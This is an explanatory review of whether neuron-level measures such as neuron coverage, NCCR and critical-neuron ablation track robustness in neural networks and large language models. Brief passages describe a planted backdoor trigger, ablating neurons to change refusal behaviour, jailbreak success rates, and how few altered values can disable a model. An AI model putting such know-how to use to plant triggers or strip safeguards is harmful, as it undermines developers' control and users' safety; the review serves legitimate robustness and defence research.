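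Many recent language models don't use ReLU, and this exact rescaling fails with some other activation functions. In models with a gate, however, one of the two sets of incoming weights usually has no non-linear function after it, so multiplying that set by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 has the same effect as in the table. Copying a neuron works with any activation function.

### Scores that survive both changes

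Rescaling or duplicating a neuron doesn't change its MaxCorr score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale and both copies of a duplicated neuron have the same best match in another model. But duplication can change a summary of those scores. If 5 of a network's 100 neurons have a good match and someone duplicates the other 95, the share of neurons with a good match falls from 5% to 2.6%, even though the network's function is unchanged.

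If a layer has no non-linear function, even the correlations can change. Suppose a network should output x₁ + x₂. One version could have a neuron for x₁ and a neuron for x₂, both with an outgoing weight of 1. Another could have neurons that compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with outgoing weights of 1 and 0. Both networks always give the same output. But if x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the highest correlation between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is only 0.71.

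*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) proves that in two-layer networks of this type, robustness to input noise leaves the internal activations largely unconstrained, while robustness to weight noise forces them to reflect the structure of the task. Simulations of non-linear networks gave similar results. Ablating a neuron counts as weight noise, because setting its activation to zero has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero.

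Input robustness depends only on the output a network gives for each input. If a neuron-level score differs between two networks that compute the same function, it can't equal input robustness, and no formula can convert it into input robustness without further information about the network. A score that was the same for all networks computing the same function would depend only on that function, so in principle one could calculate it from inputs and outputs alone. Examining neurons might still reduce the computation needed to estimate it.

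### Networks that training produces

The argument leaves open whether a neuron-level score tracks input robustness in the networks developers train, which may rarely resemble the constructed ones. Gurnee and colleagues found many universal neurons that seemed to have the same function, including 105 that responded to the marker at the beginning of a text, but very few had nearly identical weights.

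Researchers have faced a similar objection to sharpness, a measure of how quickly a network's error rises when its weights change. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that rescaling can change a network's sharpness without affecting its predictions. Research on sharpness continued because a measure that fails on specially constructed networks may still work on ordinary ones. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* treats resistance to rescaling as desirable but not essential, and adds that a measure unaffected by rescaling may still change under other alterations that preserve the network's function. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a measure tracks performance in ordinary networks.

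Ablation robustness may be linked to input robustness. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that near-duplicate neurons may make partly independent errors, which average out when the network combines them. Suppose three neurons detect the same word, each misses it in 20% of misspelled texts, and the network follows the majority. If the neurons are exact copies, they fail together, so the network also misses the word in 20% of those texts. If their errors are independent, at least two neurons fail, and the network misses the word, in only 10.4%. In both cases the network could lose one neuron and still recognize the correctly spelled word, so an ablation test on clean text would not distinguish exact copies from neurons that help with typos. Recording which neurons fail on the same misspelled texts would distinguish them.

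## Neuron coverage as a measure of testing

Software engineers have run experiments of this kind on neuron coverage, including one with a hundred trained networks. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates. Measuring it requires no labels, probe, retraining or description of what each neuron responds to, so none of the three criticisms in *SYNAPSE* obviously applies.

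### From lines of code to neurons

The idea of neuron coverage comes from code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. Tests can't catch a bug on a line they never run, so low coverage suggests that the tests are incomplete. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard for critical software that requires the tests to run every statement.

Code coverage says little about a neural network, because much the same code runs for every input and the learned weights determine the result. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, demonstrated this on 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering systems for cars and malware detectors. Ten random inputs were enough to run 100% of the code in every case, but they activated between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed counting neurons instead of lines:

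neuron coverage = (neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one input) / (all neurons)

The printed formula requires a neuron to exceed the threshold on every input, but the text and the experiments require only one.

Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to code coverage. A line of code either runs or doesn't, but a neuron takes a range of values, so someone has to choose the threshold at which it counts as covered. Failures can also depend on combinations of neurons. Pei and colleagues imagine a classifier that mistakes a clown for a car when its "nose" and "red" neurons are both highly active. A photo of an ordinary face and a photo of a red car would together cover both neurons without revealing the mistake.

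### The criteria on four neurons

Ma and colleagues wanted criteria "general enough to be applied to a large range" of networks, and finer than a single threshold. They first run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. Four of their criteria are:

- Multisection coverage divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and gives the share of all sections that the tests reach.
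- Boundary coverage gives the share of outer regions that the tests reach. Each neuron has two, one below its range and one above.
- Strong activation coverage counts only the regions above the range.
- Top-k coverage gives the share of neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one input.

Suppose a layer of four neurons is tested with three inputs, and each neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 4 on the training data.

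| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

| Criterion | What the inputs reach | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, threshold 0 | A, C and D | 3/4 = 75% |
| Basic, threshold 2 | A and C | 2/4 = 50% |
| Multisection, k = 4 | Two sections each for A, C and D, one for B | 7/16 = 44% |
| Boundary | The region above A's range | 1/8 = 12.5% |
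| Strong activation | The region above A's range | 1/4 = 25% |
| Top-1 | A and C | 2/4 = 50% |

The same three inputs score anywhere from 12.5% to 75% depending on the criterion and its settings, so a coverage figure can't be interpreted without them. If these are ReLU neurons, their outputs can never fall below 0, so boundary coverage can't exceed 50% however good the tests are.

None of the coverage formulas includes the network's answer or the correct label, so a test set could reach 100% coverage whether the network gets every question right or every question wrong. Only experiments can show whether coverage is linked to robustness, and they need to test three claims separately: that coverage measures the quality of a test set, that it helps find failures, and that it measures a model's robustness.

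### Rating a test set

Neuron coverage reflects the variety of the inputs. Pei and colleagues ran pairs of handwritten digits through a network with 268 neurons, of which about 84 were active on each image. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for images of different digits. A test set with all ten digits will therefore usually cover more neurons than one with only sevens.

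The same seems to hold for language models. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five Transformers, including encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models. Coverage tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how many categories they came from in 30.

However, some criteria reach their limit too soon to be useful. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 1% of a test set is typically enough to reach the top-k coverage of the whole set, so this criterion usually can't distinguish that small subset from the full set.

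Newer criteria try to avoid this coarseness by dropping thresholds, but this causes other problems. Neural Coverage (NLC), a 2023 criterion, measures how much the neurons in a layer vary, individually and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, point out that adding tests can lower such a score. Suppose two inputs give a neuron the values 10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding two inputs with the values 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger set still includes the original two inputs.

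NLC avoids this by ignoring any input that would lower the score, but then the order of the tests matters. If the inputs with 5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25 and then to 62.5. If they come last, it stays at 100. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that reordering the same tests lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. Threshold-based criteria don't have this problem, because a neuron stays covered once any test has covered it.

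Kim and colleagues also object to judging a coverage criterion by whether it gives higher scores to more diverse test sets, because coverage and diversity are different. This objection limits what the results on language models can establish. It is reasonable to want varied inputs, but a varied test set may still miss the inputs on which the model fails.

### Finding failures

Ma and colleagues found that coverage rises when a test set includes adversarial examples. For one digit classifier, they added 10,000 adversarial images to the 10,000 ordinary test images. Multisection coverage, with 10,000 sections per neuron, rose from 39.7% to 52.3%, and strong activation coverage rose from 13.5% to 27.7%. They inferred that higher coverage may mean a better chance of detecting defects.

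But they had also doubled the number of images, and they didn't compare the result with adding 10,000 harmless ones. Ren and colleagues did make a similar comparison, on language models, and found that inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that contained noise. Most of the extra coverage evidently came from the inputs being new, not from the failures they caused.

A stronger claim is that deliberately raising coverage uncovers more failures. DeepXplore starts with an input that several networks classify alike and changes it step by step until one of them disagrees with the rest. It can also try to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. Pei and colleagues ran this search three times on digits, with and without the coverage goal.

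| Run | Disagreements without the goal | Disagreements with the goal | Coverage without the goal | Coverage with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

Pursuing coverage produced 10% to 14% fewer disagreements. Pei and colleagues argue that the number of disagreements alone is a poor measure, since many can have the same cause, and that the coverage goal made the images more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the average pixel difference between the altered images and the original, which does not show whether the altered images differ more from one another.

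In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) investigated this question by adding a reward for higher coverage to existing adversarial attacks. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural images and predictions more biased toward particular classes. They concluded that raising coverage may not be a meaningful goal when generating tests.

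*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that coverage-guided testing seemed to work at first because the methods were already searching for adversarial examples, and that search probably found the failures. Later comparisons support this. In *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020), Yan, Tao and colleagues compared coverage-guided tests with gradient-based attacks such as FGSM and PGD, and the attacks found more failures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated and extended that work, with the same result. Model quality didn't improve as coverage rose, and examples that increased coverage were no better than others.

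The results for language models are slightly more favorable. Ren and colleagues report that coverage guidance increased the number of adversarial examples by 4.56% according to the abstract, or 3.35% according to the introduction. They consider this gain small relative to the computation needed to monitor so many neurons.

There is also a cheaper way to choose tests. Feng and colleagues' method, DeepGini, uses only the probabilities that a classifier gives to the possible labels, and scores each input by

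1 − (sum of the squared probabilities)

An input with predicted class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.5, and one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.18. The classifier is least certain about the inputs with the highest scores. Sorting tests by this score brought failures to the front of the list more effectively than sorting them by coverage, and it required no access to the neurons.

### Retraining on the failures

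Neuron coverage might lead to more instructive failures, even if it doesn't lead to more of them. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, examined this with YOLOv3, a network that finds people in photographs of crowds. They altered images either with natural changes, such as to brightness or scale, or with an adversarial attack. An altered image counted as a bug if the network's detection score fell to 60% or less of its value on the original, or to 30% or less in a stricter version. Some of the experiments also required the altered image to activate more neurons than the original.

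They then retrained the network with the bugs added to its training data. The table shows the average improvement over the network's original score.

| Bugs used for retraining | Tested on | With the coverage requirement | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural changes | Corrupted images | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Natural changes | Adversarial images | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Adversarial changes | Corrupted images | 35.9% | 36.4% |
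| Adversarial changes | Adversarial images | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Retraining helped a great deal, but adding the coverage requirement didn't improve the results further. The results don't show that the requirement does harm, because each figure in the last column is an average of only two networks. For natural changes tested on adversarial images, the two networks improved by 58.3% and 68.6%, so a gap of three points could easily be due to chance. The requirement also excludes some bugs, so the networks in the coverage column may have had fewer new images to learn from.

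### Rating a model

Using coverage to compare models needs more justification. When a test reveals a bug in ordinary software, a programmer can improve the program by fixing the faulty code. A neural network has no faulty line to fix, and retraining can change its behavior well beyond the failures that prompted it.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the link between coverage and robustness on 100 image classifiers in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks, 14 on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 11 on small photographs (CIFAR-10). The designs ranged from small LeNet networks to a 101-layer ResNet. They then attacked each network in three ways and retrained it on each set of adversarial images, which gave 75 more. For each dataset, they ran the same test images through all the networks and calculated eight coverage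 measures.

They estimated robustness using the Lipschitz constant and the CLEVER score, neither of which requires running an attack. The Lipschitz constant limits how much a network's output can change for a given change in its input, so a lower value suggests greater robustness. For simple networks, it is the product of one number per layer, calculated from the weights. The CLEVER score estimates how large a change to an image must be before it could alter the label, so a higher value suggests greater robustness.

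Dong and colleagues compared the measures using Kendall's rank correlation. If there are no ties, this is

(share of model pairs ranked the same way) − (share ranked in opposite ways)

The correlation between basic neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores was between −0.16 and −0.29. In roughly 58% to 65% of pairs of networks, the one with higher coverage was therefore less robust. Coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive result was a weak correlation between strong activation coverage and CLEVER on CIFAR-10.

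After retraining, changes in coverage were also uncorrelated with changes in robustness, except for a negative correlation for top-k coverage on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, the improvement in CLEVER scores correlated moderately with two measures of how well the retrained network preserved the original's performance. Both measures require only the network's predictions.

Both robustness measures in the study are estimates, and the 100 networks are less independent than they seem because each group of four shares a design and a starting point. Results also varied by design, with the GoogLeNet family often showing correlations opposite to those of LeNet and VGG. But a measure whose relation to robustness changes with the design would not be useful for comparing unfamiliar models.

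Dong and colleagues suggest that coverage may be so easy to achieve that it cannot distinguish robust networks from fragile ones. It is also unclear why high coverage on a fixed set of tests should be a good sign. Low coverage might mean that the tests missed part of the network, or that the network normally uses few neurons at a time, as T5 does, but neither would show how the network handles altered inputs.

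Researchers have not yet run a comparable study on language models. Ren and colleagues examined whether coverage is useful for rating test sets and generating failures, but not whether it can be used to rank models by robustness.

### Measuring how much the neurons change

In *NCCR*, Pu, Song and Wang (2025) tried to turn coverage into a robustness score, the neuron cover change rate (NCCR). They observed that images of the same class activate similar neurons, and argued that it therefore makes little sense to try to activate as many neurons as possible. Instead, they measure how much the activations change after a slight change to the input. Smaller changes in the activations should mean a more robust network.

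The procedure has three steps: run an image through the network and record the activations, add a little random noise and record them again, then measure the distance between the two sets. In the four-neuron example, input 1 gives (3.5, 0, 0.5, 0). If noise changes this to (3.2, 0, 0.9, 0), the distance is

√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5

Basic coverage with a threshold of 0 would be 50% both times, so NCCR detects a change that coverage misses. The paper's abstract refers to "specifically chosen neurons", but the definition of NCCR uses the output of each neuron and gives no rule for choosing among them.

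Pu and colleagues tested NCCR on three versions of a LeNet-5 for digits and three versions of a ResNet for CIFAR-10. One version of each was trained normally, one was trained on images from the PGD attack, and one was trained with a related method by Madry and colleagues. Pu's team added ten sets of random noise to the test images and calculated each network's NCCR. The networks had the following accuracies.

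| Images | Ordinary training | PGD images | Madry method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clean | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.5% |
| Digits, random noise | 85.3% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Digits, PGD attack | 0% | 93.7% | 94.2% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 95.0% | 87.3% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 93.5% | 87.2% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD attack | 0% | 47.2% | 47.3% |

On both datasets, NCCR was much higher for the network with ordinary training than for the other two, and slightly lower for the Madry version than for the version trained on PGD images. This ranking matches the networks' accuracy under attack, and calculating NCCR required no adversarial examples.

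However, this test is lenient. It uses only three networks per dataset, and the large difference in NCCR is between networks trained against attacks and networks that weren't. The two more robust CIFAR-10 networks differ by only 0.1 points of accuracy, which is too little to show whether NCCR can rank networks of similar quality. Pu and colleagues also checked the ranking against only one attack, PGD, which was also used to generate training images.

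The CIFAR-10 results also show that the usefulness of NCCR as a measure of robustness depends on how one defines robustness. Under random noise, the network with ordinary training had the least stable neurons and lost the most accuracy, 1.5 points compared with less than 0.1 for the others. Yet it classified noisy images more accurately than they did. NCCR ranks this network last, but it would be the better choice for a developer who expected noise but no attacks.

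The paper also uses other attacks, but for a different task, detecting adversarial images. Pu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the changes in activations for clean images and images from one attack, then tested it on other attacks. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, a classifier trained on FGSM images reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the C&W attack, which searches for very small changes, but 0.893 on JSMA, which changes a few pixels a lot. Detection therefore carries over to some unfamiliar attacks, but it does not show which of two models is more robust.

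Their work on backdoors shows that the amount of noise can reverse the result. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. In this case, the rule assigned a particular label to any image with a small white square in the corner. Images with the square had a lower NCCR than clean ones under weak noise, so they looked more stable, but they had a higher NCCR when the noise was strong enough to destroy the picture. Anyone using NCCR to compare models would have to fix the noise level in advance and show that the ranking doesn't depend on it.

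Networks of different designs are also hard to compare, because the distance grows with the number of neurons and the size of their activations, and rescaling can change that size without affecting the network's answers. Pu and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing networks with the same structure. Dong and colleagues published their 100 networks, so a harder test would be to calculate NCCR for each one and compare it with accuracy under attacks not used in training.

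### Easy to reuse, but not a measure of robustness

Neuron coverage is easy to apply to different models, and the basic version appears fairly repeatable. The order of the tests does not affect coverage, which varied by less than three percentage points across DeepXplore's three searches without a coverage goal.

Yet Dong and colleagues' results show that a measure can be portable and repeatable and still fail to track robustness. A new method that addresses *SYNAPSE*'s three criticisms therefore still needs separate evidence that its scores correlate with failures on altered inputs.

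## Critical neurons whose removal disables a language model

Qin and colleagues found that setting a handful of neurons to zero makes a large language model produce gibberish. Their method needs no labels, particular task or training, so it is nearly as portable as neuron coverage and is the strongest counterexample to the criticisms in *SYNAPSE*.

### Ranking by noise, then ablating from the top

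The method has two stages. The first ranks the neurons using a single text, a 30-token passage from Wikipedia. Qin and colleagues add random noise to the embeddings (the token vectors that enter the first layer), run the model and record how far each neuron's activation moves from its value on the clean text. They do this 100 times:

importance = average over 100 runs of |activation on clean text − activation on noisy text|

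If a neuron has the value 8 on clean text and 2, 5 and 11 in three noisy runs, the differences are 6, 3 and 3, and its importance is their average, 4.

In the second stage, they set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until the model's perplexity on clean text is at least ten times its original value. Perplexity is

exp(−average of log P(token))

where P(token) is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens. The neurons at zero when perplexity reaches the threshold are the critical neurons.

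This search tests only one set of each size, which makes it feasible for very large models. It assumes that the neurons most sensitive to noise are also the most critical to the model.

### Three to 45 neurons

Qin and colleagues tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found between 3 and 45 critical neurons in each, with a median of five. The table shows six of the models, with their perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

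| Model | Critical neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 17.7 | 1.6 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5.4 | 3.9 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 28 | 9.4 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |

The paper's abstract attributes an increase of 20 orders of magnitude to the 72B model, but the results show it only for Gemma 7B.

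Three of the largest models also scored zero on seven benchmarks after the ablation, even though some of the scoring was lenient. On one mathematics benchmark, for instance, a response passed if it merely contained signs of mathematical reasoning, such as arithmetic symbols and words like "therefore". A score of zero there means the model no longer produced anything like an answer. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, produced a row of backslashes when asked for the capital of France.

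The list of critical neurons hardly depends on the text used to find it. Qin and colleagues tried 16 texts, including news and biographies in five languages, on a 70B DeepSeek model and found the same three neurons each time. Only very short texts were unreliable. With fewer than ten tokens, the number of critical neurons found in Llama 3.3 70B varied between 10 and 39 instead of settling at seven.

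The same neurons are also critical in closely related models. Setting the seven neurons found in Llama 3.3 70B to zero in Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, without a new search, raised perplexity from about 4 to more than 20 million in both. The procedure also works on unrelated models, but the neurons have to be found again.

### Why so few neurons matter so much

Most critical neurons are in the first and last few layers, in the final step of the feed-forward layer (the multiplication by W_out). Extremely large activations may partly explain this. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied these "massive activations" in six models. In each model, a single number, always at the same position in the input to one feed-forward layer, controlled whether they appeared.

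Qin and colleagues argue that critical neurons are not merely outliers in scale, because the collapse was the same at three levels of numerical precision. This result rules out rounding errors as the cause, but the neurons could still have massive activations, which a ranking by size of change would tend to favor.

Their scaling experiment on Llama 3.3 70B fits this explanation. Halving the activations of the seven neurons raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, and reversing their signs raised it to 26, but setting them to zero raised it to 3.9 million. Keeping these activations large seems to matter more than preserving their sign.

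### Mild alone, catastrophic together

Qin and colleagues also ablated every combination of the four critical neurons in two small Llama models. These are the resulting perplexities.

| Neurons set to zero | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
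| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Because of this pattern, any score that adds up the effects of single neurons misses the effect of removing them together. On the logarithmic scale that Qin and colleagues use, where 1 means a tenfold rise in perplexity, the four neurons in the 1B model score 0.013, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.005 when ablated alone. These add up to 0.04, which predicts a perplexity of 19.6. Ablating all four together scores 4.95, a rise of about 90,000-fold. Including the interactions within pairs and triples doesn't help much, since an estimate based on all 14 smaller combinations predicts a perplexity of only about 38.

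An additive score can therefore rank groups of neurons in the wrong order. Suppose four other neurons score 0.05 each and don't interact. Their total of 0.20 is five times that of the critical group, but removing all four raises perplexity by only 58%. A whole-model score that averages the damage from removing one neuron at a time would also be misleading, because it would make Llama 3.2 1B look very robust.

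Simple redundancy can produce this pattern. If a later layer needs a signal of at least 1, and each of four neurons supplies 1, removing any three has no effect. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons behind the choice of a word after "an", and these back one another up in a similar way.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that measuring units one at a time in the intact model can miss a backup completely. A backup that acts only when another unit fails can have the same activation, sensitivity and ablation effect as an irrelevant unit. They propose a score that compares two situations:

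(effect of removing the unit after the main units are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

Researchers tested this on attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, in GPT-2 small instead of on neurons. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three main heads help the model choose "Mary". Removing them changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all 11 heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The new score distinguished the backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score calculated on the intact model. However, a researcher has to know which main units to remove first.

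Interactions are not always so important. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) tested 184 pairs of highly ranked neurons in Llama 3.2 3B and found that their interactions were noisy and didn't add up to a consistent correction, so it kept an additive ranking as a first approximation. But testing pairs would also have missed the collapse in Llama 3.2 1B, where removing the most damaging pair of critical neurons raises perplexity by just 10%.

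### Keystone neurons and stronger controls

In May 2026, Ji, Chen and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*. They counted every output of the weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward steps as a neuron. They gave each model four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and a multilingual task, and selected the neurons that were among the most active in their part of the network on all four. They then ablated a growing share of these, starting with the most active, until the model's abilities collapsed, and called the ablated set keystone neurons.

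In all 19 models, ablating the keystone neurons lowered accuracy to zero on four benchmarks. The controls show that removing just any small set of neurons doesn't have this effect. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 90 keystone neurons.

| Intervention | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% |
| Keystone neurons set to zero | 0% | 0% |
| Keystone neurons fixed at their average | 0% | 0% |
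| As many random neurons set to zero | 70.6% | 48.6% |
| As many neurons with large weights set to zero | 67.6% | 29.5% |
| 14,272 random neurons set to zero | 49.7% | 13.0% |
| 144,064 random neurons set to zero | 0% | 0% |

It took about 1,600 times as many random neurons to do the same damage. The result for average values answers the objection that zero is an arbitrary replacement, and suggests that these neurons do more than supply a large constant. Weight size does matter to some extent, since ablating neurons with large weights in Qwen2.5 7B lowered its mathematics score from 74.8% to 10.8%.

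Ji and colleagues repeated the search with five sets of prompts that shared no questions. The Jaccard overlap between the resulting lists averaged 0.74 to 0.97, depending on the model, far higher than for hallucination neurons.

### A stable ranking can still be wrong

High overlap shows that a ranking is repeatable, but not that it identifies the neurons most important to the model. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, July 2026) tested this by ranking the outputs of the weight matrices in five models with seven methods, then removing either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked share. If a ranking is good, removing the lowest-ranked neurons should do little harm and removing the highest-ranked should do a lot.

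The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. Stability is the rank correlation between scores based on 8 text samples and on 128.

| Ranking | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda (weights × activations) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Layer-wise relevance | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Consensus of the last two | 0.945 | 66 |

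The two most stable rankings were by far the worst at identifying dispensable neurons. Three of the rankings use attribution scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output. Layer-wise relevance divides the output's score among the neurons, working backward one layer at a time. Integrated gradients adds up a neuron's sensitivity as values gradually change.

Ji and colleagues' search also relies on average activation, so the audit suggests that neurons further down their list could be essential too, and that a stable list may not be the smallest or contain the most important neurons. The audit doesn't refute their result, because they confirmed by ablation that the model depends on the neurons at the top of the list.

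Eswar and colleagues address the objection that removing so many neurons is an artificial shock. They argue that the shock affects both halves of the test, so subtracting one result from the other cancels it out. That works only if the shock and the loss of important neurons have additive effects, which is often not true of ablations. Their random control is more convincing, since it showed no advantage for the supposedly dispensable neurons.

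In a second experiment, layer-wise relevance and integrated gradients both identified sets of neurons whose removal makes a model refuse harmful requests, although the two methods' top 1% of neurons had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.03 to 0.06. Which method did better depended on the model. A successful ablation therefore shows that removing one set of neurons is sufficient, but removing an entirely different set may work as well.

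### Is a model with 28 critical neurons sturdier than one with three?

Qwen2.5 32B may be more robust than Gemma 7B in the limited sense that it clearly held up better under neuron ablation. Its perplexity rose tenfold only after 45 ablations and didn't rise a hundredfold within 1,000, whereas three ablations pushed Gemma 7B past both thresholds.

But the count depends on the order in which the method removes neurons. Suppose a model collapses when it loses three particular neurons, which are ranked 1, 2 and 28. The search will count 28 critical neurons because it removes all 28 before the model collapses, although removing three would have been enough. The tests of every combination rule out such overcounting for two models with four critical neurons each, but for a model with 28, the count is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest set that disables it.

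Other rankings would have given very different counts. When Qin and colleagues ranked neurons in three large models by activation or gradient, ablating up to 1,000 of them raised perplexity only modestly. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing even a single weight raised perplexity by orders of magnitude. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) reports that masking at most 0.0002% of their weights made several models collapse. Masking the same number of weights, chosen by size or gradient alone, didn't consistently do so.

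The number of critical neurons can also depend on the threshold for the rise in perplexity. When the threshold is a tenfold rise, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B and Gemma 7B both have three. When it is a rise of ten orders of magnitude, Gemma still has three, but the DeepSeek model has 215.

Six models appear in both Qin's and Ji's studies, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model | Critical neurons (Qin) | Keystone neurons (Ji) |
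|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct | 3 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 3 | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 3 | 2,090 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 4 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 10 | 1,077 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 23 | 563 |

Among the 12 pairs of models whose counts differ in the first study, the two methods rank six the same way and six the opposite way, which is no better than chance. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B is tied for the most fragile in one ranking and is the sturdiest in the other. Converting the counts to percentages wouldn't make them comparable, because Qin's figures imply about 226 million neurons in an 8B Llama model, while Ji's total is 1.2 million.

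The two studies also define collapse differently. Without its 126 keystone neurons, Qwen3 8B scored zero on all four benchmarks, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 15.7 to 23.7. A search that stops at a tenfold rise in perplexity would have missed this failure.

A different measure might allow fairer comparisons. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) amplifies one neuron at a time until the model's output becomes repetitive, then divides the required dose by the dose predicted from the model's weights and a single run. For 24 random neurons per model, the average ratio was between 1.37 and 1.65 in five Qwen and Llama models but 0.31 in Gemma 3, which suggests that Gemma is about five times as fragile. Because the measure adjusts for each model's scale, it avoids some of the problems of a raw count, but it still tests robustness to changes in neurons, not inputs.

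### Does the count predict failures on changed inputs?

Qin's first stage uses noise only to rank the neurons, not to test input robustness. The perplexity that determines the count comes from clean text. The noise has a standard deviation of 5, while embedding values in Llama models are typically far below 1, so, unlike a typo, it overwhelms the original text.

Only one of these studies connects the size of a critical set with deliberate changes to the input. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2026, first released in December 2025), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro ablated neurons in two models that answer questions about images until perplexity jumped and the output no longer matched the image. LLaVA 1.5 7B collapsed after losing four or five neurons in its language component, the same ones for all ten kinds of object tested. InstructBLIP 7B collapsed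 only after losing 1,000 to 14,400 neurons, depending on the kind of object and which part of the feed-forward layer they ablated.

Lu and colleagues note that this agrees with another study, in which jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules) succeeded 89% of the time on LLaVA and 33% on InstructBLIP. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models, and resistance to jailbreaks may reflect safety training more than general robustness. Lu and colleagues also ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone but InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by sensitivity, and this difference may explain part of the gap in the counts.

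A better test would use one fixed procedure to count the critical neurons in a few dozen models, then compare the counts with the accuracy each model loses on a benchmark like Brittlebench. Even a strong correlation would hold only for similar models, because duplicating a model's neurons can change the count without changing any of its answers.

### Exposure to faults in a few units

The ablation results are relevant to a different risk, damage to the model itself. Anyone who can alter a few values inside Llama 3.3 70B can disable it, and a routine check of one neuron at a time wouldn't reveal the danger. Developers could use the list of critical neurons to decide which parts to monitor, restrict access to or store in duplicate. The list could also help when they compress a model by removing neurons or storing weights less precisely.

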